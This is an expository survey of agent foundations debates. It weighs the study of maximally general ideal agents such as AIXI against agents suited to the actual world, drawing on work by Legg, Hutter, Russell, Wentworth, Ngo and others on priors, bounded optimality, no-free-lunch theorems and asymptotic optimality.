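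One commenter argued in a long critique that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it can be formalised, and that people don't tell stories about elegant mathematics that never found a use. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a few successes of abstract thought, such as information theory and Einstein's work on simultaneity, account for a large share of scientific progress. Both points seem right, but they don't settle whether agency resembles computation. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that studying agency may be more like studying complex systems, where researchers prove some neat results but often have to observe or simulate to find out what happens. He considers the question open and thinks that only developing the theory will answer it.

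Even a perfect parallel with Turing would give limited support to studying the maximally general agent. Turing's machines have unlimited tape and time, and to that extent the parallel favours unbounded analysis. But Turing described what every computer can do, not the best possible computer, and people came to trust his definition partly because Alonzo Church's very different one picked out the same computable functions. AIXI is the best agent according to one prior, and it has no comparable support from independent definitions. Altair himself rejected a commenter's suggestion that he was theorising about idealised superintelligent systems. He wants to know what agency is, and hopes for predictions that people can test on current and near-future systems. Such a theory would hold for every agent, as Turing's holds for every computer, and AIXI would be only one case.

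## The case for studying agents suited to our world

A theorist who wants to study agents suited to the actual world can keep most of Legg and Hutter's method. Their score is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across all computable environments, so the simplest change is to choose weights that reflect which environments matter in the actual world.

### Weights that reflect this world

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that universal weights heavily favor simple tasks, in many of which a very simple program does better than the smartest human. They also object that other agents almost never appear. If a rival's program takes 100 bits to write down, adding the rival to an environment divides that environment's weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so an agent that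 can't deal with rivals at all loses almost none of its score. They compare such an evaluation to evaluating intelligent agents for Mars. They also cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills. A measure that leaves out other agents may therefore leave out much of what distinguishes human intelligence.

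This complaint applies more to the score than to prediction. If a universal predictor met the rival, the limit on its total extra log-loss would rise by only about 100 bits, however long the two interacted.

As a replacement, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with a random environment and $m$ random agents, and shorter programs are more likely in both cases. The agents then interact and collect rewards between $-1$ and 1. At each step, an agent whose average reward so far is $R$ dies with probability

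$$\frac{\delta(1-R)}{2} + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small constants, and a new agent takes its place. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an agent that always earns the top reward has a 1% chance of dying at each step and an 82% chance of lasting 20 steps. An agent that averages zero has a 6% chance of dying at each step and a 29% chance of lasting 20. After $i$ steps, an agent $\pi$ occupies a given place in the population with some probability $q_i(\pi)$. The weight of an environment $\mu$ containing agents $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$ is then

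$$2^{-K(\mu)} \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j).$$

As $i$ grows, agents that do well among other agents become more common.

The model leaves out most of biology and keeps only the fact that minds in this world develop among other minds. All the agents have the same body, none reproduce or mutate, and a new environment sometimes replaces the old one, so agents suited to a single environment do not last. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rejected a more obvious way to be realistic, copying the surroundings of human adults or children, as too human-centred and as useless for measuring anything far beyond human intelligence. So even these critics of universal weights wanted to keep a good deal of generality.

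The new distribution is uncomputable, and it leaves many choices open, such as the number of agents and the death rate. For practical use, the paper suggests a series of tests in which agents that pass one level are placed alongside the candidates at the next. It also notes that a universal distribution could give almost the same weights on some universal machine, though finding that machine would be about as hard as defining the new distribution directly. A theorist can therefore build facts about this world into the universal prior by choosing the right machine, but somebody has to discover those facts first.

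Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, leaves the weights for the theorist to fill in. His measure of "pragmatic general intelligence" also separates goals from environments:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu)\; \gamma(g,\mu)\; \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\; V^\pi_{\mu,g,T} .$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. Keeping warm might have a large weight in a cold room and none in a desert. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if $T$ is a sensible length of time for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, the first second of a game is too short to judge a chess player. $V$ is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal over that time.

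Goertzel's "efficient" version divides each reward by the computing resources the agent used. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 with 100 units of computation and another earns 0.6 with 10 units. The first has the higher pragmatic score, but the second has the higher efficient score, 0.06 against 0.009. The division can also favour agents that do almost nothing. An agent that earned 0.01 with a tenth of a unit would score 0.1, higher than both. Goertzel mentions an alternative that treats saving resources as a separate objective to balance against the others.

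He measures breadth separately, as the entropy of an agent's competence across contexts. An agent that does equally well in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, while an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of zero, however well it does there. This lets a theorist call an agent very capable in its own world without calling it broad.

The limited version of AIXI searches through every program up to a certain length and running time. Goertzel concludes that a system people could build would replace this search with shortcuts that work well for the goals and environments it actually meets. Its designers would then have to find out what those goals and environments are like. The formula for pragmatic intelligence doesn't provide this information, because $\nu$ and $\gamma$ have to be set using knowledge of the world.

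### The best program for a given machine

Better weights do not remove the assumption of unlimited computation. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed an ideal that depends on the machine an agent runs on. A perfectly rational agent, in their terms, follows the policy with the highest expected score $V$ over a weighted class of environments $\mathbf{E}$, as AIXI does for the computable ones. Often no program can follow this policy, because the next observation arrives before the machine has worked out what to do. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the program

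$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run. In words, it is the program that scores highest among those a given machine can run in a given environment class.

Chess under tournament rules shows the difference. A personal computer could in principle search the game to its end and find the best move, but it would lose on time long before it finished. If the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, there are at most $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs it can hold. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one that the machine can run has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters, although nobody knows which one.

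Russell and Subramanian then find such programs for a much simpler machine, which sorts mail. A letter arrives, the machine runs one or more rules for reading the address, and it must send the letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. In a small example, three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 10 seconds. When it comes, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished.

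The 7-second rule gives the best answers, but it finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Suppose the program instead runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between the second and seventh seconds, when only the first rule has finished, and a 30% chance that it falls later. This sequence is therefore worth $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, the highest value any sequence can achieve. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule finishes in 3.5 seconds, and running it alone becomes the best choice, with a value of 0.455. The best program therefore depends on the machine, even when the letters and rules stay the same.

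Limits on computation can also change what kind of behaviour is best. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When players with unlimited computation play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. The theorem shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A theory of unlimited players would therefore fail to predict the cooperation that limited players can sustain.

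This approach conflicts with Yudkowsky's advice to solve a problem first with infinite computing power. Russell and Subramanian believe that programs designed to reach the right answer eventually may be poor starting points for finding good bounded programs, though they call this belief unproven. They observe that engineers often ignored such theory and worked by trial and error, and that there was little theory of how to design a strong program even for chess. Deep Blue's builders later used both the idea of a game tree and a great deal of engineering, so its victory doesn't settle the argument.

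One drawback of bounded optimality is that a theorem about the best program for one machine may be useless for another, as in the mail-sorter example. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This weaker requirement lets them construct a single program that handles many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a short deadline, then the best for a deadline twice as long, and so on. In the three-rule example, this program is worth about 0.55 on a machine four times as fast, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

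Researchers may also learn very little from the best program. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded from the example of a philosophy department's admissions procedure that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. This is a serious problem for agent foundations, because researchers in the field want to understand agents as well as obtain good ones. The definition alone also doesn't tie an agent to our world, since $\mathbf{E}$ could contain every computable environment, so someone still has to decide which environments to include.

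### Which assumptions work here

In the comments on MacDermott's post, DragonGod objected to normative work on the grounds that only observation can settle such choices. DragonGod asked which priors suit our universe, what efficient approximations exist for common problems, and how well learning algorithms generalise on them, and expected the answers to constrain what intelligent systems in our universe can look like. DragonGod argued that nobody can develop an adequate theory of alignment "from the null string as input", because a theory built without such data would probably fail to describe any real system and so would not help make one safe.

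DragonGod's example of a maximally disordered universe shows that every theory of intelligence has to assume some structure in the world. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a related result about learners' performance averaged over all possible problems.) Legg and Hutter already assume some structure by considering only computable environments, so DragonGod must also argue that computability is too weak an assumption to yield a useful theory.

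A defender of the universal prior can reply that an agent doesn't need the right assumptions in advance, because it will learn which regularities hold here. The bound on prediction errors supports this for an ideal predictor. But DragonGod's question about efficient approximations concerns machines that can't consider every program. They must use shortcuts, and which shortcuts work depends on what their problems have in common. DragonGod also argues that comparing all possible actions in a rich environment takes so much computation that real agents mostly rely on learned habits that worked in the past, and so suspects that maximising expected utility is "anti-natural" for intelligence in our universe. That conclusion is much more speculative than the premise about computation, since a collection of habits can still produce behaviour close to a maximiser's.

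The commenter who critiqued Altair's *Agent foundations* at length made a similar complaint about evidence. Altair had said he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. The critic answered that researchers find out by experiment whether a mathematical model corresponds to anything. For every simplified model that predicts well, vastly more look just as good on paper and fail. Altair could not experiment on the powerful agents he worried about, but he could easily test his ideas on current AI models, which are somewhat intelligent and agent-like. If a theory explains nothing about these models or about humans, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first very powerful systems.

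The critic also asked which parts of a system's thinking a theory of agents describes well, a question that Altair's approach seemed unable to answer. People behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and the same may be true of future AI. Finding out which respects would require data that nobody has yet collected. This is a good objection to Altair's claim that researchers lack understanding rather than information. The critic's claim that theory developed without experiments has universally failed is weaker. The critic defends it against examples such as Einstein's by saying that those theories succeeded only after people tested and corrected them. That shows that theories need testing at some stage, but not that they need it at the stage Altair says he has reached.

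### Momentum or fitness

These complaints reflect a doubt that intelligence has a simple theory. In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the opposing attitude "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his definition of it as a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". A physicist can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of evolutionary fitness, but no equation gives an organism's fitness from a few basic traits. To work it out, a biologist would have to describe nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

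Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitations available at the time. AIXI did not change his mind. He regarded it as a brute-force method, and no more a simple and powerful theory of intelligence than physics is a simple and powerful theory of biology. He later described the disagreement in a way he thought was better, as one about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems they are worried about.

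One commenter replied with a story about two groups of early astronomers. The first insists that planets move in perfect circles, and the second says that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors will discover the real orbits, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Ngo answered that the story works because it is about astronomy. Among people studying what makes companies succeed, those who experiment and collect cases would make progress, while those seeking exact rules might spend years refining elegant equations based on false simplifications.

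Other researchers doubted that this was the real disagreement. One said that his view of MIRI's research would hardly change if he became very sceptical about realism. The wiki page has "something like" in its title because people disagree even about what the dispute is.

By his own account, Ngo has since changed his position dramatically, and he now holds something close to the view he had criticised. But he has not moved towards studying AIXI. More recently, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he called agency's principles "scale-free", which would mean that technical alignment researchers can learn from what economists, sociologists and students of politics have observed. A researcher can therefore believe that agency has simple laws and still look for them in existing agents. People who doubt simple theories often also prefer to study this world, but neither view requires the other.

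### Bacteria and markets as data

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth argues that MIRI had asked "not-quite-the-right-questions" because its researchers put design ahead of understanding agents in general. His main example is proof-based decision theory, in which an agent chooses by proving statements about what would follow from each action. Someone who wanted to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would not start with that theory.

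Wentworth makes the same criticism of MIRI's work on tiling agents, which are agents that make copies of themselves. MIRI modelled them as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth sees an agent that copies itself as a basic model of evolution. The next step would be to let the copies vary slightly, work out what happens over many generations, and compare the result with how organisms evolve. The proof-based version suits one kind of AI and can't be compared with evolution in this way. Wentworth acknowledged that MIRI's researchers differed a good deal from each other and had been moving in his direction, and he still considered MIRI the best organisation for this kind of work.

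He expects a general theory to be easier to find than a narrow one, because biology, economics and machine learning already provide data about agents. He also expects it to be more useful, since it should apply to whatever kind of AI people build. A theory is general in this sense if it covers many agents rather than many environments, so the theory of AIXI is as narrow as a theory can be.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Wentworth gives two examples of the data he has in mind. The first is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar although its measurements are very noisy. The cell attaches phosphate groups to sensor molecules on its surface when they detect sugar, and removes the groups at a steady rate. If the sugar level is high but constant, the number of phosphates drifts back to normal, so it stays high only while the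 sugar level is rising. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar level rises. When the level falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

Biologists describe a bacterium as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations cover only the chemistry and don't mention goals or beliefs. Wentworth wants a method for inferring the goals from the chemistry. He thinks the same method would help with neural networks, which are too large to understand by reading the numbers inside them.

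His second example corrects an existing theory of ideal agents. Coherence theorems appear to show that an agent must be maximising expected utility if nobody can extract money from it through a series of trades. Financial markets are very hard to extract money from, so Wentworth looked for a market's utility function. He found a result in economics showing that even ideal markets don't have one.

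For example, suppose a market contains 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Ann always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and one third in Google, and Bob does the reverse. If they are equally rich, they invest equal amounts in the two stocks, so one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with four fifths of the wealth, 60% of their combined wealth is in Apple and 40% in Google, so an Apple share trades for one and a half Google shares. Ann and Bob hold the same total shares in both cases but will accept different exchanges, so no utility function over the total holdings can describe the market. An outsider still can't drain money from it, because Ann and Bob have already made every trade that would benefit them both. Any trade that reduced their total holdings would leave at least one of them worse off, and that person would refuse.

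Wentworth concludes that the coherence theorems rely on a hidden assumption, that an agent's preferences do not depend on how it reached its present position. Studying markets, a real kind of agent, exposed this fault in the mathematics of ideal agents. The example gives less support to the demand for experiments, because economists proved the result about markets mathematically.

### Broad optima

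Training and evolution are both searches. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters step by step to improve their score, while evolution changes genomes through mutation and selection. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that these searches find optima that are broad, meaning they cover a large part of the space of possible parameters or genomes, and robust, meaning they still work after small changes in the environment.

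Suppose that, in a row of 1,000 possible designs, one scores 100, a block of 200 neighbouring designs elsewhere in the row each score 99, and the rest score nothing. A theory of the best agent picks out the design that scores 100, but a search that tries 50 designs at random has only about a 5% chance of finding it and is almost certain to find one in the block. Copying errors increase the block's advantage. If each copy shifts one place along the row, every copy of the best design scores nothing, while nearly all copies of designs in the block still score 99. Someone who wants to predict what the search will produce should study the block.

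A theory of the single best agent doesn't distinguish a narrow optimum from a broad one, because both are optima. The distinction doesn't even apply to AIXI, because its definition specifies behaviour and contains no parameters that a search could vary.

A defender of ideal theories could explain part of this by changing the objective. If copying errors are certain, a designer who wants the best results from the next generation should also choose the block, which makes robustness part of the ideal. But that doesn't explain why the random search would probably end up in the block even if copying were perfect. That outcome depends on how the search works, so the score alone isn't enough to predict it.

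Wentworth thinks broad and robust optima explain, among other things, why real agents can generalise, tend to compress information, and are goal-directed. His favourite example is modularity, the division of a system into parts whose components interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. Organisms are very modular, and researchers have found signs of modularity in neural networks. Wentworth admits that the arguments are still informal and hopes to turn them into selection theorems.

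He told AXRP that researchers do not yet have the right definition of modularity. The usual measures treat a network as a graph and count connections, whereas he wants to measure how information flows between parts. With the wrong definition, a theorem would need very restrictive assumptions and would prove little.

Wentworth also wants to keep mathematics alongside observation. A researcher could train many networks, measure the modularity of each, and fit a curve to the results, but Wentworth expects the curve to work well only within the range of the data. An explanation of why modularity appears would show which conditions it depends on, so people could apply the explanation to new systems. Wentworth uses existing agents mainly as a source of concepts for theorems, while the critic of Altair's essay wants to use them for tests that could refute a theory. The critic cites Wentworth's model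 of human values as an example of theorising that ignored contrary evidence.

### A betting rule that selection favours

Wentworth has a further example of something that an account of ideal rationality leaves out. The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much to stake on each of a long series of bets. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, and always stakes the same fraction $f$ of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows on average by

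$$g(f) = 0.6 \ln(1+f) + 0.4 \ln(1-f)$$

per bet. The slope of $g$ is zero when $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. The Kelly criterion is to stake this fraction. Staking 20% each time makes log-wealth grow by about 0.020 a bet, so a gambler who wins six bets out of ten ends up with about 1.22 times her original wealth. If she stakes 40% instead, $g$ is slightly negative and her wealth shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour.

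If the gambler wanted to maximise her expected wealth, she would stake everything on each bet, since staking a fraction $f$ multiplies expected wealth by $1 + 0.2f$. Over ten bets, this would multiply her expected wealth by 6.19, compared with 1.48 for the Kelly gambler. But a single loss would leave her with nothing. Her average is high only because winning all ten bets, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, would multiply her wealth by 1,024.

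Suppose a thousand gamblers stake everything on each bet and another thousand follow the Kelly criterion, each with separate bets. After ten bets, about six of the first group still have any money. After twenty, there is about a 4% chance that any of them do. By then the Kelly gamblers are all still betting, and a typical one has about one and a half times her original wealth. An observer who arrived at that point would find a population that staked 20% each time, although nobody had told them the rule and none of them had to understand it.

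This is why Wentworth counts the Kelly criterion as a strong descriptive principle for agents in suitable environments. He cites Demski's argument that the criterion is not a rule of ideal rationality. An ideal agent maximises the expected value of whatever it cares about, so it should stake everything if it cares about money itself, but 20% if it cares about the logarithm of its money. Expected utility theory allows either goal and gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Selection does, because repeated bets eliminate nearly all the agents that stake everything.

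The prediction holds only if gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next, the series is long, and ruined gamblers stay ruined. If someone gave every gambler fresh money before each bet, those who staked everything would survive and earn more on average. So the principle is part of a theory of particular environments, and researchers have to check whether the agents they care about operate in such an environment.

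Wentworth concludes from examples like these that researchers who start from ideal principles miss important properties of agents and overlook basic questions, such as what a goal is. He has seen no sign that starting from existing agents would cause someone to miss an important principle. He knows of philosophical arguments to the contrary but does not expect them to create a serious technical problem.

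In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that a very powerful AI may resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles *E. coli*. Wentworth agreed that ideal agents matter, because they are the limit that real agents approach, with humans closer to it than bacteria and bacteria closer than rocks. But researchers can't find the right mathematics for that limit by searching through all possible theorems. They need some source of information about what the ideal looks like, and he thinks real agents provide it. If real agents don't match the current theory of ideal ones, he takes that as a strong hint that the theory is wrong. The hint is strongest in a case like the market, which meets the theory's own standard of not losing money but still violates its conclusion. A bacterium that doesn't match the theory may simply be far from ideal.

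## Whether "best across all environments" is well defined

To call one agent the best across all environments, a theorist has to combine its results in different environments into an overall score. The simplest way is to weight every environment equally, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner then does better than any other.

### Sixteen rules

Suppose a learner must learn an unknown rule that takes two bits and outputs 0 or 1. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. The learner sees the correct outputs for 00, 01 and 10, and has to guess the output for 11. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, and they give different outputs for 11. If all three outputs were 0, for example, the rule could be "always 0" or AND, which outputs 1 only for 11. Whether the learner guesses 0 or 1, it is right for one of these rules and wrong for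 the other. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of three outputs, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 rules.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a general version. If there are $k$ possible answers and every rule is equally likely, any learner's expected error rate on unseen cases is $(k-1)/k$, whatever examples it has studied. That is 50% with two possible answers and 90% with ten. Under equal weights, the answers a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it hasn't. Even if the sky had been blue every day for a thousand years, it would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

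These theorems weight all rules equally, which is a strange assumption. A rule for 20-bit inputs is a table of about a million answers, and nearly all such tables are patternless. Weighting them equally means assuming that somebody filled in the table by tossing a coin, and nobody expects to learn a table like that. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption "misguided" for this reason. People often cite the theorems to argue that nobody can build a general-purpose learner and that designers should concentrate on particular domains. That argument would settle the dispute over research targets in favour of actual-world agents, but it depends on equal weights.

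### Breaking the tie with simplicity

The universal prior gives more weight to rules with shorter programs. Suppose that in some programming language "always 0" takes 2 bits and AND takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. After three answers of 0, a learner that guesses 0 for the last input is right with probability 8/9, which breaks the tie.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner always beats chance under the universal prior if the set of inputs is large enough and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the answers. They call this result "extremely weak". To get a stronger one, they define a learner that adopts the simplest rule that fits its examples. Suppose there are $n$ cases and the learner sees the answers to a small random fraction $\theta$ of them. If the true rule has complexity $K$, the share of the remaining cases that the learner gets wrong is at most roughly

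$$\frac{2K}{n\theta}.$$

With a 10,000-bit rule and a hundred million cases, a random 1% of the answers is enough to keep the error rate to about 2%.

The learner also needs examples that cover the range of possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and the correct answer is the string's first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Random examples would have made the true rule obvious. This matters a lot for agents, because their actions determine which examples they see.

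Some experimental evidence supports the simplicity weighting. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports tests on rules that take seven bits as input. A neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses both beat chance when the true rule was fairly simple. Averaged over all possible rules, they would be right only half the time, so they have an advantage only if the rules people care about are simpler than most.

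The advantage is much smaller when a system has to search instead of predict. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) considers a program that looks for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one point at a time. Some search methods do better than others if simpler functions get more weight, but the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method.

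The cause is a kind of function that is simple but hard to search. Suppose one point in a million has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. Specifying where the 1 is takes only about 20 bits, so functions like this keep a fixed share of the prior's weight however many points there are. But the zeros give no clue to where the 1 is, so if it is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the constants in their theorems may be tiny and practical methods may still differ a lot. Their result does show that the best options in a simple world can be hard to find even when the world is easy to predict.

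### What justifies the weights

Everitt and colleagues defend the universal prior by arguing that if a computer program generated the data, it is natural to treat all programs alike, which means producing them from random bits. They also say that the prior favours structure without favouring any particular kind, and that it agrees with Occam's razor.

The argument from random programs depends on the programming language, since a string of random bits is a program only in some language. The claim to favour no particular kind of structure also depends on it. In a language where AND took 2 bits and "always 0" took 5, the learner with three answers of 0 would guess 1, just as confidently as before.

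The appeal to Occam's razor doesn't have this weakness if it rests on experience. Scientists have found that simple hypotheses usually predict better than complicated ones that fit the same data. This is a good reason to use a simplicity prior in our world, but evidence from our world can't show that an agent with that prior is the best across all computable worlds. On this defence, the theory of the maximally general agent already contains an empirical assumption, though a much weaker one than researchers who study actual-world agents want to make.

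### Predictors forgive a bad machine, agents may not

In the theory, choosing a programming language means choosing a universal machine. This choice makes only a limited difference to prediction. If a 300-bit program lets one machine run everything written for another, any environment's complexity on the first machine is at most 300 bits greater than on the second. The bound on a universal predictor's total extra loss therefore rises by at most 300 bits. That increase may be serious for someone with only a few data points, but it stays the same however long prediction continues.

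No such guarantee exists for AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any policy $P$ that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $P$. If the agent ever departs from $P$, $\nu$ gives it zero reward for ever. The dogmatic prior produces the mixture

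$$\xi' = 0.95\,\nu + 0.05\,\xi .$$

Suppose $P$ earns an average of 0.1 points a step, where 1 is the most any agent could earn. If the agent leaves $P$, it expects to earn nothing with probability 95% and at most 1 point a step with probability 5%. Its expected reward from leaving is therefore at most 0.05 points a step, so it stays with $P$.

While the agent follows $P$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 95% and 5% even after a million steps. To tell them apart and correct its beliefs, the agent would have to leave $P$, which it considers too risky unless its prospects under $P$ become very poor. By the general theorem, for any threshold above zero, some universal prior makes AIXI follow $P$ as long as $P$'s expected future reward stays above that threshold.

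The dogmatic prior is a universal prior. Every computable environment keeps at least a twentieth of its former weight, so a predictor that used $\xi'$ instead of $\xi$ would lose at most $\log_2 20$ (about 4.3) extra bits, however long it ran. An agent that makes the same change, however, can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If $P$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI gets a third right forever, although it could get half right by tossing a coin. The dogmatic agent may learn how the sequence continues, but it doesn't act on that knowledge because it believes that doing so would lose it all future reward.

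The Legg-Hutter intelligence score has the same weakness, because it uses the same weights. AIXI gets the top score under the weights of the machine that defines it. Under another machine's weights, its score can be arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score almost 1. For any policy a computer could follow, including "do nothing", some weights put its score arbitrarily close to the top.

A second construction removes the agent's influence altogether. Suppose the agent lives for $m$ steps and has two possible actions. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program starts with a key of $m$ random bits. At each step, the machine swaps the agent's two actions only if that step's bit is 1. The environment receives a random action whatever the agent chooses, so every policy has the same expected reward and counts as optimal. This case is easier to dismiss, because every program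 on the machine is at least $m$ bits long and a longer-lived agent would need a different machine.

### Comparing agents without weights

A theorist might hope to avoid weights by comparing agents one environment at a time. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of universal Turing machine, and for years its theorists counted this in its favour.

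Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For example, a rival policy that supposedly improves on "do nothing" must act differently from it at some point, say at step 10. In one possible environment, everything proceeds as usual until step 10, after which an agent that did nothing at that step gets full reward forever and any other agent gets zero forever. A short program can produce this environment, so it belongs to the class, and the rival does worse in it. The same argument works for any policy against any rival. It also works in much smaller classes, because each of these environments needs only a finite number of states.

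This result is a problem for the research target itself because it doesn't depend on AIXI, the choice of machine or limits to computation. If an agent is "best across all environments" when no other agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another, then every agent is best. The phrase can single out an agent only if we weight the environments.

### Success in the long run

Another way to avoid weights is to judge agents only by how well they eventually perform, since an agent can't act perfectly in a world it doesn't yet know but may learn to. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap averaged over time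 shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. To keep the mathematics manageable, the paper covers only computable environments that involve no chance.

They prove that no agent meets the strong standard if its discounting of future rewards is computable, as all the usual discounting rules are. Suppose that at each step an agent can go up for half a point or down for nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of down moves, because these would keep lowering its expected reward. Now change the environment so that, after that stage, a long enough run of down moves unlocks a full point at every later step. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees exactly what it saw before and goes on collecting half a point. No agent can be optimal in both environments, because the original requires it to stop exploring eventually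 and the changed one requires it to continue.

The weak standard allows an agent to explore for ever, but no computer program without access to random numbers can meet it either. For any such program, there is an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action and gives a full point for any other action. The program never scores, while an agent that always chose a different action from the program's would get a full point every time. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could meet the weak standard, though they think it unlikely.

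With unlimited computation, whether a weakly optimal agent exists depends on how the agent values the future. One exists if each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. This agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class and normally acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step $t$, it starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, and the burst lasts about $\log t$ steps. It therefore starts about 14 bursts on average in its first million steps, none much longer than 20 steps. The bursts must keep getting longer because reaching a reward may take a long sequence of actions. But Lattimore and Hutter give a discounting rule that makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, and under that rule even an uncomputable agent can't be weakly optimal.

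AIXI also fails the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would meet it, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. This result is a problem for only one definition of the maximally general agent, because the agent with random bursts is just as general and does not stop exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under both standards, an agent that falls into a trap with no way out and no reward counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do any better from there. Meeting either standard therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids disaster.

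### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

The environment that defeats an agent by copying it has a counterpart in prediction. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that for any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the earlier ones, there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the program predicts. The sequence is about as simple as the program, because producing it takes only a copy of the program and an instruction to reverse its output.

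A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of about $n$ or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it fails to learn would be one of those it was supposed to learn. Legg also shows that the program need not be much more complex than this, by constructing a predictor of complexity about $n + 2\log_2 n$ that learns them all. So learning every sequence of complexity up to a million bits takes a predictor of about a million bits, even with unlimited time and data.

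Solomonoff's predictor escapes this limit only because no computer can run it. Legg presents his result as a problem for people who hope the elegance of Solomonoff's predictor will guide them to a very general and powerful predictor that a computer can run. Such predictors exist, but none has a short description. He adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about these predictors.

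This limit has two qualifications. First, it applies to predictors that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, but simple predictors can learn many sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually make only correct predictions on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex its beginning. Second, the limit applies to the finished predictor, and a short training procedure can produce a very long predictor if the training data supply the additional information. A simple theory of how powerful predictors arise is therefore still possible, even though the result rules out a simple program that is itself a powerful predictor.

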